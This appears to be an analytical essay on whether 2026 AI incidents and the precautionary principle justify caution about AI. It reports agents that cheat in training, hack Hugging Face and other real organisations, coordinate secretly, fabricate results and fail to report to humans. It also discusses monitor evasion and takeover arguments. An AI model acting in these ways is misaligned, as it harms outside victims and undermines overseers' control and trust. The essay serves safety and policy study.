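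Interpretability research could make developers less dependent on a model's written reasoning, because it directly studies the activity inside the model. Gurnee and colleagues reported advances in July 2026. To close the gap, such methods would have to explain the behavior of agents that work for days, and be reliable enough to show when an agent's written reasoning is false.

### Aligning models with people's intentions

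Alignment would be keeping up if serious unintended behaviour did not become more common as models became more capable, including in situations that developers had not foreseen. The July incident is evidence of a failure in training, because OpenAI found that the research model had earned rewards for similar conduct. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained the original anyway, copied it and received a reward, which made such behaviour more likely. Cheating and unauthorised probing of computer systems increased over the training runs that OpenAI reviewed. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as frequent but became more serious.

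OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. That fairly describes why it happened in July, but each of these conditions could easily recur. OpenAI writes that it is difficult to make every training problem solvable, and persistence is one of the qualities that make agents worth paying for.

In the transcripts, many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One of them reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This evidence contradicts a late July article in Fortune (2026), which suggested that the AI did not know it was hacking. The agents' doubts occasionally changed what they did. One agent refused to join in, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulation. Between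 three and six agents considered reporting the activity to a human, but none did.

In preliminary experiments, however, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise outside systems fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers use. Alignment thus depends heavily on the setting. This is reassuring for customers, but less so for research inside AI companies, where models often run without those instructions and software.

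OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) seems to conflict with this. In a full simulation with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The findings could both be correct, because OpenAI compared how often the models broke restrictions across its evaluations, while AISI counted completed attacks of one kind, and a more skilled model finishes more of the attacks it starts. A model can therefore be better aligned than its predecessor and still more dangerous, if its skill has grown faster than its alignment.

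Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment in its models as low. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though it also has the best access to the evidence. The risk can be low even if the models have many minor failures, because it depends on how much damage a model could do as well as how often it misbehaves.

People who think alignment research will keep pace expect AI to do much of it. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in August 2026 that automated researchers, AI systems that carry out research, had reduced alignment failures. If this continues to work with stronger models, faster AI progress would also speed up safety research, and premise 2 would be much weaker. But the results are hard to check, because a system that has to lower a measured failure rate might cheat the measurement, as the ExploitGym agents tried to do. Its supervisors would need an independent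 way to detect this.

### Containing models when alignment fails

Containment would be keeping up if barriers held against the strongest models with their safeguards off, or if developers noticed a breach and stopped it before it harmed outsiders. OpenAI had several chances to stop one. In May, during training, agents began using the shared repository to ask one another for missing files, and on about 26 May an internal team saw them using it as a message board and gaining internet access without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run where agents were using the repository in the same way. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.

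The repository broke down under the agents' activity on 4 July. Investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it, and OpenAI rebuilt it and changed its defences. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for handling incidents understood why the message board mattered. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI linked the breach to its own agents only on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, while investigating an alert about its infrastructure.

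AI also helped the defenders. An AI-assisted monitoring system detected the intrusion at Hugging Face, and the company then used AI to analyse over 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing the attack data because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights that it could run on its own computers.

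On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. One of the models, Mythos 5, made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. According to The Decoder, METR has recorded 44 cases in which the big developers' agents went against what users wanted, escaped from a test or fabricated results.

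AISI, a government body that specialises in testing AI, had an incident of its own between 25 and 28 July. In 10 of 122 runs, agents that were supposed to solve a cybersecurity challenge took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet, according to AISI. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber safeguards disabled. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. In a passage of its technical paper quoted by Willison, AISI wrote that the attempts failed and that it knew of no resulting harm. Scientific American reported that AISI saw "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours". Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that AISI asked people to interpret the incident with "caution and nuance", and that neither model is on sale in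 the configuration it tested.

### Poor operations or uncontrollable AI

These incidents may reflect careless testing more than the nature of AI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. Schneier compares the breach to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the internet in 1988. The worm had no intelligence, so an escape from a laboratory does not by itself show that AI is beyond control.

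The agents' behaviour partly supports this view. They tried hard to get around automated checks, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that the agents wanted to avoid detection by people. When Hugging Face cancelled their credentials, some of the remaining agents noted the loss and waited. OpenAI stopped the evaluation soon after it began investigating the alert. Nothing in either account suggests that people had lost the ability to shut the agents down, so the incident was not a loss of control in the full sense.

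Poor operations are nonetheless a failure of control, since people and procedures are part of any system of containment. Three organisations with exceptional expertise made comparable mistakes within a few months. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) does not blame operations alone, and describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. The operational argument does change the remedy, because if better isolation and faster responses can prevent such breaches, the breaches justify strict rules for testing more readily than a halt to development.

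OpenAI has made many changes of this kind. It has tightened the isolation of risky work, and staff must now pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In August OpenAI required its strictest security for all work on Astra, and many workloads were still on hold until they met that standard. The company believes its new chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it in hindsight, and the monitoring relies on written reasoning, which is less informative in Astra. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot.

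Of the four gaps, the one in containment has the strongest evidence. Companies admitted real breaches against their own interest, and outsiders partly confirmed them. The breaches show that containment practice was behind in 2026, but not that it must stay behind. A year without breaches by stronger models would be good reason to think the gap had closed. The evidence for a gap in explanation is weaker, since it comes mainly from one company's tests of one new model. But that gap may be harder to close, because even the most careful test cannot recover reasoning that a model never wrote down. Measurement has clearly fallen behind on long tasks, while the evidence on alignment is too mixed to show a trend.

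## Whether mistakes could be corrected afterwards

Engineers have made most technologies safe by trial and error. Boilers burst and aircraft crashed, investigators worked out why, and designers and regulators changed their rules. If premise 3 is true, some AI failures could not be undone, so governments could not rely on waiting for real failures and then correcting them.

Self-driving taxis show the method working well. According to Skorburg's *Will AI Harm Us?* (2026), Waymo spent over a decade developing its cars before it opened a driverless service to the public. It began with safety drivers, inside a fixed area of suburban Phoenix with new roads and reliably sunny weather. By June 2026 its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads.

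### What trial and error needs

Trial and error works when people notice an error, survive it, can reverse its effects, and have time to respond before something worse happens. Waymo's trials met these conditions well enough. A crash is obvious and harms only a few people, and the company can take its cars off the road and decide when to expand the area where they drive.

People can correct a mistake only after noticing it, and they may not notice mistakes by advanced AI promptly, or at all. Hugging Face spotted the July 2026 intrusion, but OpenAI didn't connect it with its own agents until a week after the attack ended. Errors that look like ordinary work, such as slightly biased advice to millions of people, would be harder to spot.

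Humanity has survived every AI failure so far. Future failures could be larger, because a developer runs many copies of the same model and all the copies share its flaws. Whether a failure could be too large to survive depends on abilities that no system has yet shown.

Errors are easy to reverse while a model runs only on its developer's computers. But nobody can recall weights that have been published or stolen, and an army or a hospital that has reorganised itself around AI cannot quickly return to its old methods.

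The time available to correct mistakes depends on how fast developers move. Skorburg notes that they release AI agents whose abilities are far ahead of their reliability, the opposite of Waymo's approach. He thinks this gap protects people from a sudden AI takeover for now. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, for example, would complete a plan of 500 independent steps less than 1% of the time. But agents can notice and repair their own mistakes, so the protection is weaker than this calculation suggests. Skorburg also expects the gap to close.

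### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* why people often correct technologies too late. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what effects it will have. Once the effects are clear, industries and habits have already formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. An early British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. By the time people understood the effects of traffic on air and cities, millions of them depended on driving.

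Faster progress can drastically shorten the period in which people know what a technology does and can still change it. Suppose a technology takes 12 years to become entrenched, researchers need 4 years to establish its effects, and a legislature then needs 3 years to act. The period lasts 8 years, and the law passes 5 years before the technology is entrenched. If the technology spreads twice as fast while research and lawmaking take as long as before, it is entrenched after 6 years. The period shrinks to 2 years, and the law passes a year too late. If the technology spreads three times as fast as at first, it is entrenched after 4 years, just as researchers establish its effects, and there is no time left to change it.

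Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. AI development may also be speeding up. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR concluded in November that AI development at Anthropic, measured by test scores, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

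Software is easier to correct than roads and power stations, since a developer can change a model overnight. Researchers might also use AI to discover a technology's effects sooner. In the example above, if research also went twice as fast, the law would arrive with a year to spare.

Collingridge advised people to choose technologies that they can still change later, with errors that are quick and inexpensive to detect, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the dilemma. By his standard, the worst decisions are those that nobody can reverse.

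### Why law falls behind

Legislators usually act after a visible harm, and then they have to agree on a text, pass it and set up an agency to enforce it. By then the technology may have changed. Post-training, for example, has already complicated rules based on the size of a training run. Liability law adapts more easily because courts can apply old principles to new cases, but it compensates victims after the harm, so it depends on the victims being alive and the defendant being able to pay.

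Mother Jones reports that requirements for independent audits are slowly emerging in the United States from state laws, agreements with the White House and negotiations in Congress. Until those requirements are in place, outside evaluators have only the access that companies choose to give them. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that President Trump has signed orders to limit state regulation and prefers a voluntary arrangement in which intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release.

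In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. The statement says that society may need "the option to buy time" and that the necessary tools do not exist. If building them takes years, a government that starts only when it needs them will be too late.

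### Routes to irreversible harm

Extinction is the clearest case of a mistake that could not be corrected. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton mentions engineered viruses and devastating cyberattacks as possible means. But killing everyone is much harder than killing many people. Survivors of even an enormous disaster could change course, unless the system that caused it was still working against them.

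Lasting loss of control could happen without any deaths at first. In Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), David Krueger, who runs the non-profit Evitable, describes a gradual route in which people delegate more and more decisions to AI, including whom to kill in war. They could reverse any one of these steps, but each also removes some of the human skill and authority needed to reverse the rest. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, fears a faster route. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

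AI could also entrench the power of a small group. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, and many dictatorships have fallen when these people refused to cooperate. A government or company whose AI systems did this work would no longer need their cooperation. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, considers fears of an AI takeover overblown and told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger". His view is a problem for advocates of caution because strict licensing could reduce the first two dangers while leaving AI in the hands of a few approved companies.

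### Whether the first serious failure could be the last

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the strongest version of premise 3 in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument is roughly as follows.

1. Nothing stops AI from going far beyond human ability.
2. Developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, so they cannot inspect what a system is aiming at.
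3. Training a system to behave well doesn't ensure that it has the intended goals, especially once it can alter itself.
4. A system with other goals has reason to behave well until people can no longer stop it.
5. A superintelligence that reached that point would defeat any attempt to correct it.

Developers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to take over, but those methods must work the first time they are used on a system strong enough to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach once it has left.

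The second step has good support, since even the investigators of the July incident disagreed about what the agents were trying to do. The third is plausible because OpenAI's training had rewarded cheating. But training also produces models that do most of what people ask, so it is uncertain how far a future system's goals would stray. Apollo Research's finding that models act covertly less often when they suspect a test is some evidence for the fourth. The fifth is the most speculative. It depends on how much a superintelligence could do through the machines and people available to it, and on whether other AI systems would oppose it.

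Critics reply that weaker systems will fail first. If capability grows gradually, developers will build many models that are neither harmless nor unstoppable, and some will misbehave clumsily enough that people catch them. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that developers will then train away the failures they can see, which does little to show that a system able to hide its intentions is safe. Early failures are useful warnings only if later ones would have similar causes. An abrupt intelligence explosion would also leave few intermediate systems to learn from.

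### Whether the incidents of 2026 served as warnings

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the incidents support the critics' reply. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026), they observe that the agents' behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. The public reaction was fierce, even though the harm was small. Narayanan and Kapoor leave open whether companies will change meaningfully.

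OpenAI tightened its procedures after July, but it had missed earlier chances to stop the agents, and another agent got past its restrictions in September. A warning therefore does not guarantee a correction, even at a company with strong reasons to make one.

People also disagree about whether the incidents are a warning about misaligned AI or about careless companies. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two longtime critics of environmental catastrophism find little evidence that the agents acted of their own will, though they consider such tools dangerous. Both sides can support isolating tests better, but they disagree about whether that would be enough for stronger systems.

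### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor make the larger argument that society will usually have time to correct its mistakes. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The term doesn't imply that AI is trivial, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent.

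*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will transform society over decades, because a new method has to pass through several stages before it changes much. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference illustrate these stages with programming. Researchers invent language models, companies build them into code editors, individuals begin to make simple apps, and eventually people reorganise their work and habits around software made for each user. Different factors slow each stage, including product design, training, regulation and the gradual reform of organisations. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

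In a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, which gives society many chances to intervene. They do not think recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because in their view an AI system cannot overcome outside obstacles by redesigning itself.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* favours resilience (the ability to absorb and recover from harm) over restrictions on who may build or possess powerful AI. It argues that keeping AI out of the wrong hands "relies on a single chokepoint", so one leak defeats it. Resilience spreads defences across society. Governments can repair vulnerable software or prepare for disease outbreaks without knowing which AI system, or which person, will cause the next emergency.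 This is a sensible answer to Collingridge's dilemma because it requires little foresight, but it works only for harms that leave a society able to recover.

The essay's forecasts have had mixed results. Stanford HAI reports that 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025, which looks much faster than the decades the essay forecast. But it also found that use of AI agents was still at an early stage, and buying a tool is a smaller change than reorganising work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a founder who says his AI turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Such claims cast some doubt on the prediction, but they come from people selling forecasting systems and do not compare AI with trained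 human teams on geopolitical questions. A third prediction, that AI would not outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, is difficult to test ethically.

Their view of safety has changed most. In 2025 they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". By September 2026 they said control was unsolved and needed urgent investment. They admitted they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking, and had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing. The last admission weakens their central argument, because nobody had deployed the research model behind most of the July attack, so the slow spread of products did not protect Hugging Face.

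In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, rejects the essay's claims about slow diffusion, speed limits, superintelligence and control. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the simpler objection that a technology's gradual initial effects do not show it will keep behaving like past technologies. Slow diffusion is a good reason to expect time to correct harms that grow with use, such as job losses, but a much weaker one for harm that a single system could cause from inside one laboratory.

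### Estimates of the probability of catastrophe

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the group invited researchers who had published in six leading venues and collected the answers in December 2024. About 10% responded, which left 1,580 people after AI Impacts removed those invited by mistake. They were asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%.

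People often misreport this result. A guest on TVW described it as a 10% chance that AI "kills us all", but the question also covered futures in which humans survive without power.

Other surveys were about different events. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports one by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports another by the news site Cybernews. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* compares two groups chosen because they disagreed, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers an audience at Harvard University.

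| Source | Who answered | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDTV | More than 270 AI experts | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years, without more safeguards | 10% |
| Alliancy | 103 AI researchers | Catastrophe caused by AI this century | At least 10%, according to over four in ten |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 22 AI experts and forecasters | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 20% in the concerned group, 0.12% in the sceptical group |
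| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Audience members before the event | Extinction or similar loss of power if AI develops unimpeded | Median between 40% and 60% |

These numbers are weak evidence about the size of the danger. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against, and skill at building AI does not imply skill at predicting its effects on society. Hinton considers 10% a reasonable estimate of the chance of human extinction within a decade, but he also says that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, listed in *At a glance*, that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy.

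Survey results depend heavily on who is asked, as the Harvard audience shows. AI Impacts thinks its own sample probably contains too few people from frontier AI companies, which now publish less in the venues it sampled from.

The wording of a question can matter just as much. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how AI Impacts framed its extinction question. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that four versions of the question produced similar answers in 2023. That makes it less likely that the answers were a product of the wording, but people can give consistent answers to a question none of them knows how to answer.

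Forecasters also make different assumptions about what governments will do. Someone may give a low probability because they expect strict regulation, so their estimate isn't an argument against regulating. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that even among the AI Impacts respondents, the middle half of the estimates ran from 1% to 25%.

The surveys show that many AI researchers take the possibility seriously, so the concern is not fringe. Researchers who share it still disagree about what to do. When AI Impacts asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace and 34% a slower one.

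## What the precautionary principle says

Nobody has proved that AI will speed up explosively, escape human control or cause permanent damage. Premise 4 is that a threat can be grave enough to justify action before such proof exists. The best-known rule of this kind is the precautionary principle, which people often sum up as "better safe than sorry". Much of its appeal comes from past mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Regulators ignored early warnings because nobody had proved that asbestos caused lung disease. By the time scientists had proof, it was often too late to prevent severe harm.

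"Better safe than sorry" is too vague to apply, and official documents express it as several different rules. In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson argued that these rules have the same structure. A damage condition specifies the kind of harm that counts, and a knowledge condition specifies how much people must know about the threat. If both conditions hold, the rule calls for a remedy. Changing any of these parts can turn a mild rule into a drastic one.

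### Three texts compared

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, is one of the most quoted versions of the precautionary principle. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote another version, the Wingspread Statement, at a meeting in 1998. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains how the Commission intended to use the principle in its decisions.

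| Text | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment | "lack of full scientific certainty" | No postponing of "cost-effective measures" on grounds of uncertainty |
| Wingspread | "harm to human health or the environment" | Cause and effect "not fully established scientifically" | "precautionary measures should be taken", and the proponent of the activity bears the burden of proof |
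| Commission | Danger to the environment or to human, animal or plant health, beyond the level of protection a society has chosen | "reasonable grounds for concern" after a scientific evaluation that cannot settle the risk | A proportionate measure, open to review, or a reasoned decision not to act |

Rio applies only to serious or irreversible damage, while Wingspread applies to any harm to health or the environment. Unlike either, the Commission sets a minimum amount of evidence. It also gives governments the most freedom in how to respond, letting them pass a binding law, pay for research, warn the public or do nothing.

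None of the texts mentions AI. Applying them to a loss of control over AI means treating that loss as a threat to human health, which is reasonable if people might die but less so if they would only lose power.

### Weak, mandatory and strong forms

The weak form of the precautionary principle states only that uncertainty does not excuse inaction, and it leaves open whether to act. The Rio Declaration is usually read as an example of this form. A government violates the weak form by refusing to act until scientists are certain, but not by refusing because the measure would cost too much.

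A mandatory form of the principle requires governments to act once the two conditions hold. Wingspread is an example, and some lawyers read Rio the same way. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, a judge of the International Court of Justice, who thought the principle could amount to "an obligation to take action". In 2016 the European Union's highest court held that EU lawmakers had to act once they knew of serious scientific information about possible health risks from a new product.

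The strong form forbids an activity until someone has shown that it is safe. Under the World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, an activity "should not proceed" where people do not fully understand its possible harms. Many countries apply a similar rule to medicines, pesticides and food additives, which companies may not sell until they have produced evidence of safety. The European Commission accepts this approach for such products but refuses to make it a general rule. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of EU policy, authorities must decide case by case whether a producer has to prove that a product poses no danger.

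The argument for caution needs only the weak form at this stage. Premises 5 and 6 are meant to show separately that the action is worth its drawbacks and would work. Some advocates rely on the strong form, which by itself would require stopping a project before anyone had weighed the drawbacks.

### How plausible a threat must be

The philosopher David Resnik limits the precautionary principle to reasonable measures against serious and plausible threats, so that a frightening story is not enough to justify a restriction. A threat is plausible if good scientific arguments support it, such as a mechanism consistent with existing knowledge or a similar case in the past. Resnik's test requires no minimum probability, so it can be used under deep uncertainty.

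The European Commission asks for a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible. It also tells officials to consider the views of a minority of scientists if those scientists are credible and reputable. The worry about AI easily meets this second condition, since Hinton, Bengio and many of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey share it. But their opinions are not a scientific evaluation of the hazard. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence because they show that agents can evade their operators' restrictions and attack outsiders. They make a harmful escape plausible, but the further claim that people could never regain control still rests mainly on arguments about how that could happen.

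Regulators may also judge the same evidence differently from scientists. A scientist usually assumes a substance has no effect until the data show otherwise, which keeps false claims out of the scientific record but lets some real dangers go unnoticed for years. A regulator can reasonably prefer false alarms to missed dangers. Toxicologists apply this preference when they set a limit for people by dividing a dose that seems acceptable for animals, usually by 100. AI evaluators have no established equivalent. They can measure how often a model breaks a rule in a test, but they do not know what safety margin to apply when the model works unsupervised on harder tasks.

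### Burden of proof and proportionality

The burden of proof determines who must make the case, and a separate standard of proof determines how strong that case must be. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the strong form would require proponents of an activity to show that it is safe only up to a stated threshold. Critics sometimes assume that the strong form requires certainty, which would stop nearly all new technology, but the encyclopedia calls this a misconception.

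If nobody can estimate the danger of an AI project, its developer cannot show that it is safe and its critics cannot show that it is dangerous, so whichever side bears the burden of proof loses. Much of the dispute over precaution in AI is about which side should bear that burden.

One reason to place the burden of proof on developers is that they have the information. When New Zealand challenged French nuclear tests in 1995, Judge Christopher Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice argued in a dissent that the party causing a danger may hold most of the evidence about it. Another reason is that a company has an incentive not to look for harm if it may proceed until others prove it. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri has proposed a compromise in which those who want regulation supply some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and the company must then supply information to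 obtain approval. This suits AI fairly well, since outsiders can identify a worrying pattern but often cannot examine the model that produced it.

The European Commission wants precautionary measures to be proportionate, meaning that they match the level of protection a society has chosen, do not aim at zero risk and are no more restrictive than necessary. It considers a total ban excessive in some cases and the only possible response in others. It wants officials to examine the costs and benefits of both action and inaction, though they may give health more weight than money. Measures stay in force while the science remains inconclusive and the risk is too high to impose on society, and officials must review them as knowledge improves.

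These rules are hard to apply to AI. Choosing a level of protection means deciding how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable, and if nobody could estimate the risk, a government could not tell whether a measure had provided that protection. The economist Alan Randall offers a more practical approach, in which evidence, threat and remedy depend on one another. He would accept weaker evidence for a remedy that is likely to produce more knowledge, so a requirement to report incidents would need little justification and a ban would need much more.

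### A model that would build its successor

Suppose a developer wants its newest model to do most of the research for the next one. The model has passed its safety tests, though it seemed to recognise that some of them were tests. Outside experts disagree about whether the project could lead to a loss of control, and none can justify a probability estimate. The developer asks a regulator for permission to start.

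Under the weak form, the regulator may restrict the project but does not have to. It could insist that staff approve every large experiment, or let the developer proceed freely because it thinks restrictions would cost too much. It is only barred from doing nothing on the ground that nobody has proved the danger.

Under the mandatory form, a regulator that considers the threat serious and plausible must act against it. To act proportionately, it should begin with the least restrictive measures that would give enough protection. It might require isolated computers, give outside inspectors access to the records, and let the model take over the research in stages, with a review after each. The stages would also produce evidence about the danger, and Randall favours remedies that do this. The project could go ahead on these terms, but the regulator would have to forbid it if no conditions seemed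 adequate.

The strong form forbids the project until the developer has shown that it is safe. The most useful evidence would come from a trial, but a trial is a small version of the same activity, so a literal reading would forbid that too. Medicines regulators avoid this problem by allowing tests on small groups of volunteers before approval. An AI regulator could similarly allow trials with weaker models or a small share of the research. However, if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that methods tested on weak systems may fail on strong ones, even a successful trial would prove little. Whether the project could go ahead would then depend on the standard of proof. A developer might be able to show that outside experts had repeatedly failed to break through its barriers, but it could not show that the barriers would hold against every future model.

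When a rule applies matters as much as how strong it is. A mild rule would cover this project if it applied to internal use, but even a strong rule would not if it were modelled on medicines law, which controls what companies sell.

### Hunt and Yampolskiy's demand for proof

The lawyer Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy applied the strong form to AI in a 2023 essay for the magazine Nautilus. They describe the precautionary principle as a demand for "positive proof of safety before real-world deployment", and want companies to bear the burden of proof. This describes the strong form accurately, but not Rio or the Commission's guidelines.

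They also argue that nobody could ever supply the proof. To control a superintelligence, they say, people would have to explain its choices, predict them, and verify those explanations and predictions. But developers cannot explain the decisions of today's models, and predicting a superintelligence's choices would take an equal intelligence. People could therefore have at most "probabilistic confidence" that it was under control, which Hunt and Yampolskiy consider unacceptable when so much is at stake. They conclude that developers should pause.

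If Hunt and Yampolskiy are right that nothing more than probabilistic confidence is possible, a rule that demands more amounts to a permanent ban on superintelligence rather than a pause. The standard is also much stricter than the one for medicines, which regulators approve on statistical evidence from trials. Hunt and Yampolskiy could reply that a bad medicine does not threaten everyone alive, but that difference only justifies a higher standard, not one that no evidence could meet.

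Hunt and Yampolskiy's claim that control is impossible is also weaker than they suggest. People can sometimes restrain an agent whose choices they cannot predict. A bank does not know how a clever employee might try to steal from it, but it can require two signatures for every large payment. A superintelligence might get around any such barrier, as Vinge argued in his example of the prisoner with slow-thinking captors. Hunt and Yampolskiy give good reasons to doubt that barriers would hold, but they do not prove that barriers must fail.

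### Whether international law already requires action

Druzin and colleagues argue that states have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They distinguish risks that scientists agree exist, possible risks of unclear likelihood, and risks whose existence scientists dispute. They put extinction from AI in the disputed group, but argue that the precautionary principle still covers it because the damage would be irreversible.

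They argue that the principle is a general principle of international law, not just an environmental rule. In support, they cite its influence on treaties about chemicals and biotechnology, and on the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. The legal authorities they cite in their footnotes are divided. In 2006 a WTO panel found that no international court had yet authoritatively recognised it as a general or customary rule. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only "a trend towards" that status. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that in general international law the principle applied only to the environment.

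Druzin and colleagues also claim that the principle obliges states to act, whereas a milder reading would only permit it. The seabed chamber gives this claim some support, because it held that states sponsoring seabed mining must take precautions when there are "plausible indications of potential risks". They would go further than the chamber and keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand the possible harms. They admit that reversing the burden of proof lacks enough international support. In a 2010 case about pulp mills, the International Court of Justice refused to infer such a reversal from the precautionary approach.

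The last part of the argument uses the right to life, which international tribunals can enforce. Human rights law binds states, not companies, but it obliges states to protect people, including those in other countries, from dangers that companies create. The UN Human Rights Committee says this duty covers "reasonably foreseeable threats", and it has considered the effects of sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. European judges have required states to license and supervise dangerous activities. Druzin and colleagues infer from these rulings that states have a duty to regulate AI.

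This inference is the weakest point. The human rights rulings they cite mostly concern familiar hazards, such as a waste site, a reservoir near homes or rising seas. People knew what kind of harm these could do, even if they did not know when or how much. With AI, by their own account, scientists disagree about whether the threat of extinction exists. The Human Rights Committee endorsed precaution in a passage about the environment and climate. In cases about protecting particular people, the European Court of Human Rights has asked for a "real and immediate risk". A future court could extend the law to AI, but none of the rulings they cite does so.

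Even if a court accepted the duty, the effect might be small, because states have some freedom to choose how they protect life. A modest licensing law might be enough, and Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to others. Their case is stronger when they treat precaution as a justification for regulation. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the WTO's appeal body ruled that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A state that restricted dangerous AI products could use this ruling to defend itself against a trade complaint. This defence relies only on the weak form of the principle, which is enough for premise 4.

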